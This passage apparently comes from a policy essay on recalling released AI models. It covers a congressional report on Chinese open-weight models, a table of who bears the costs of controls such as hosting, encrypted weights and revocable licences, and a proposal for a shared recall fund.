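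The chairs of two House committees reported in November on American companies' use of Chinese models. They compared it to the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They warned that a model is harder to trace than that equipment because people can rename it and build it into other products. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models as an alternative (Smalley 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

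The chairs, then, object to dependence on China rather than to irrevocable weights in general. An American open model would be just as hard to recall. But they also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which would help with recalls of models from any country.

### Who pays for each control

The costs of recallability fall on different people depending on the control, and those who pay are often not those who decide.

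| Control | Developer | Customer | Researcher or small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Pays for servers and loses buyers who need local use | May lose the model at short notice | Cannot examine the weights or keep an old version |
| Encrypted weights | Builds the software and manages the keys | Buys suitable servers and renews leases | May be unable to afford the servers or fine-tune the model |
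| Licensed chips | Depends on licences for its own chips | Risks losing everything that runs on a chip | May wait for permission to run a new model |
| Permission for each prompt | Answers every request | Loses offline use and some privacy | Depends on the owner for every new experiment |
| Training against modification | Pays for extra training and tests | May get a less capable model | May be unable to adapt the model |
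| Revocable licence | Tracks holders and enforces the terms | Keeps a register of copies and plans for replacement | Risks building on a model it must later abandon |
| Tiered release | Pays for tests and vetting | Waits longer for the strongest models | Has to prove its identity and purpose |

Small firms are usually least able to absorb these costs. In UK AISI's network-attack simulation, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two. A small security company that tests its clients' networks every week would notice the difference, though a large bank might not. Buytaert adds that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect those laboratories from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

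Özcan and colleagues think developers who want to share powerful models should pay for vetting and sandboxes. That seems fair for a company like Meta, but a university that trains a model would need public money or a shared facility.

Someone also has to pay for the recall. If customers bear the whole cost, including months of work like DoorDash's, the developer has less reason to test carefully before release. If the developer must compensate everyone, it has a reason to delay a recall it should order. Developers could instead pay into a common fund when they release a model, and an outside body could decide on claims. A developer would then have already spent the money by the time it had to decide whether to recall the model, and customers would have less reason to keep a withdrawn model running.
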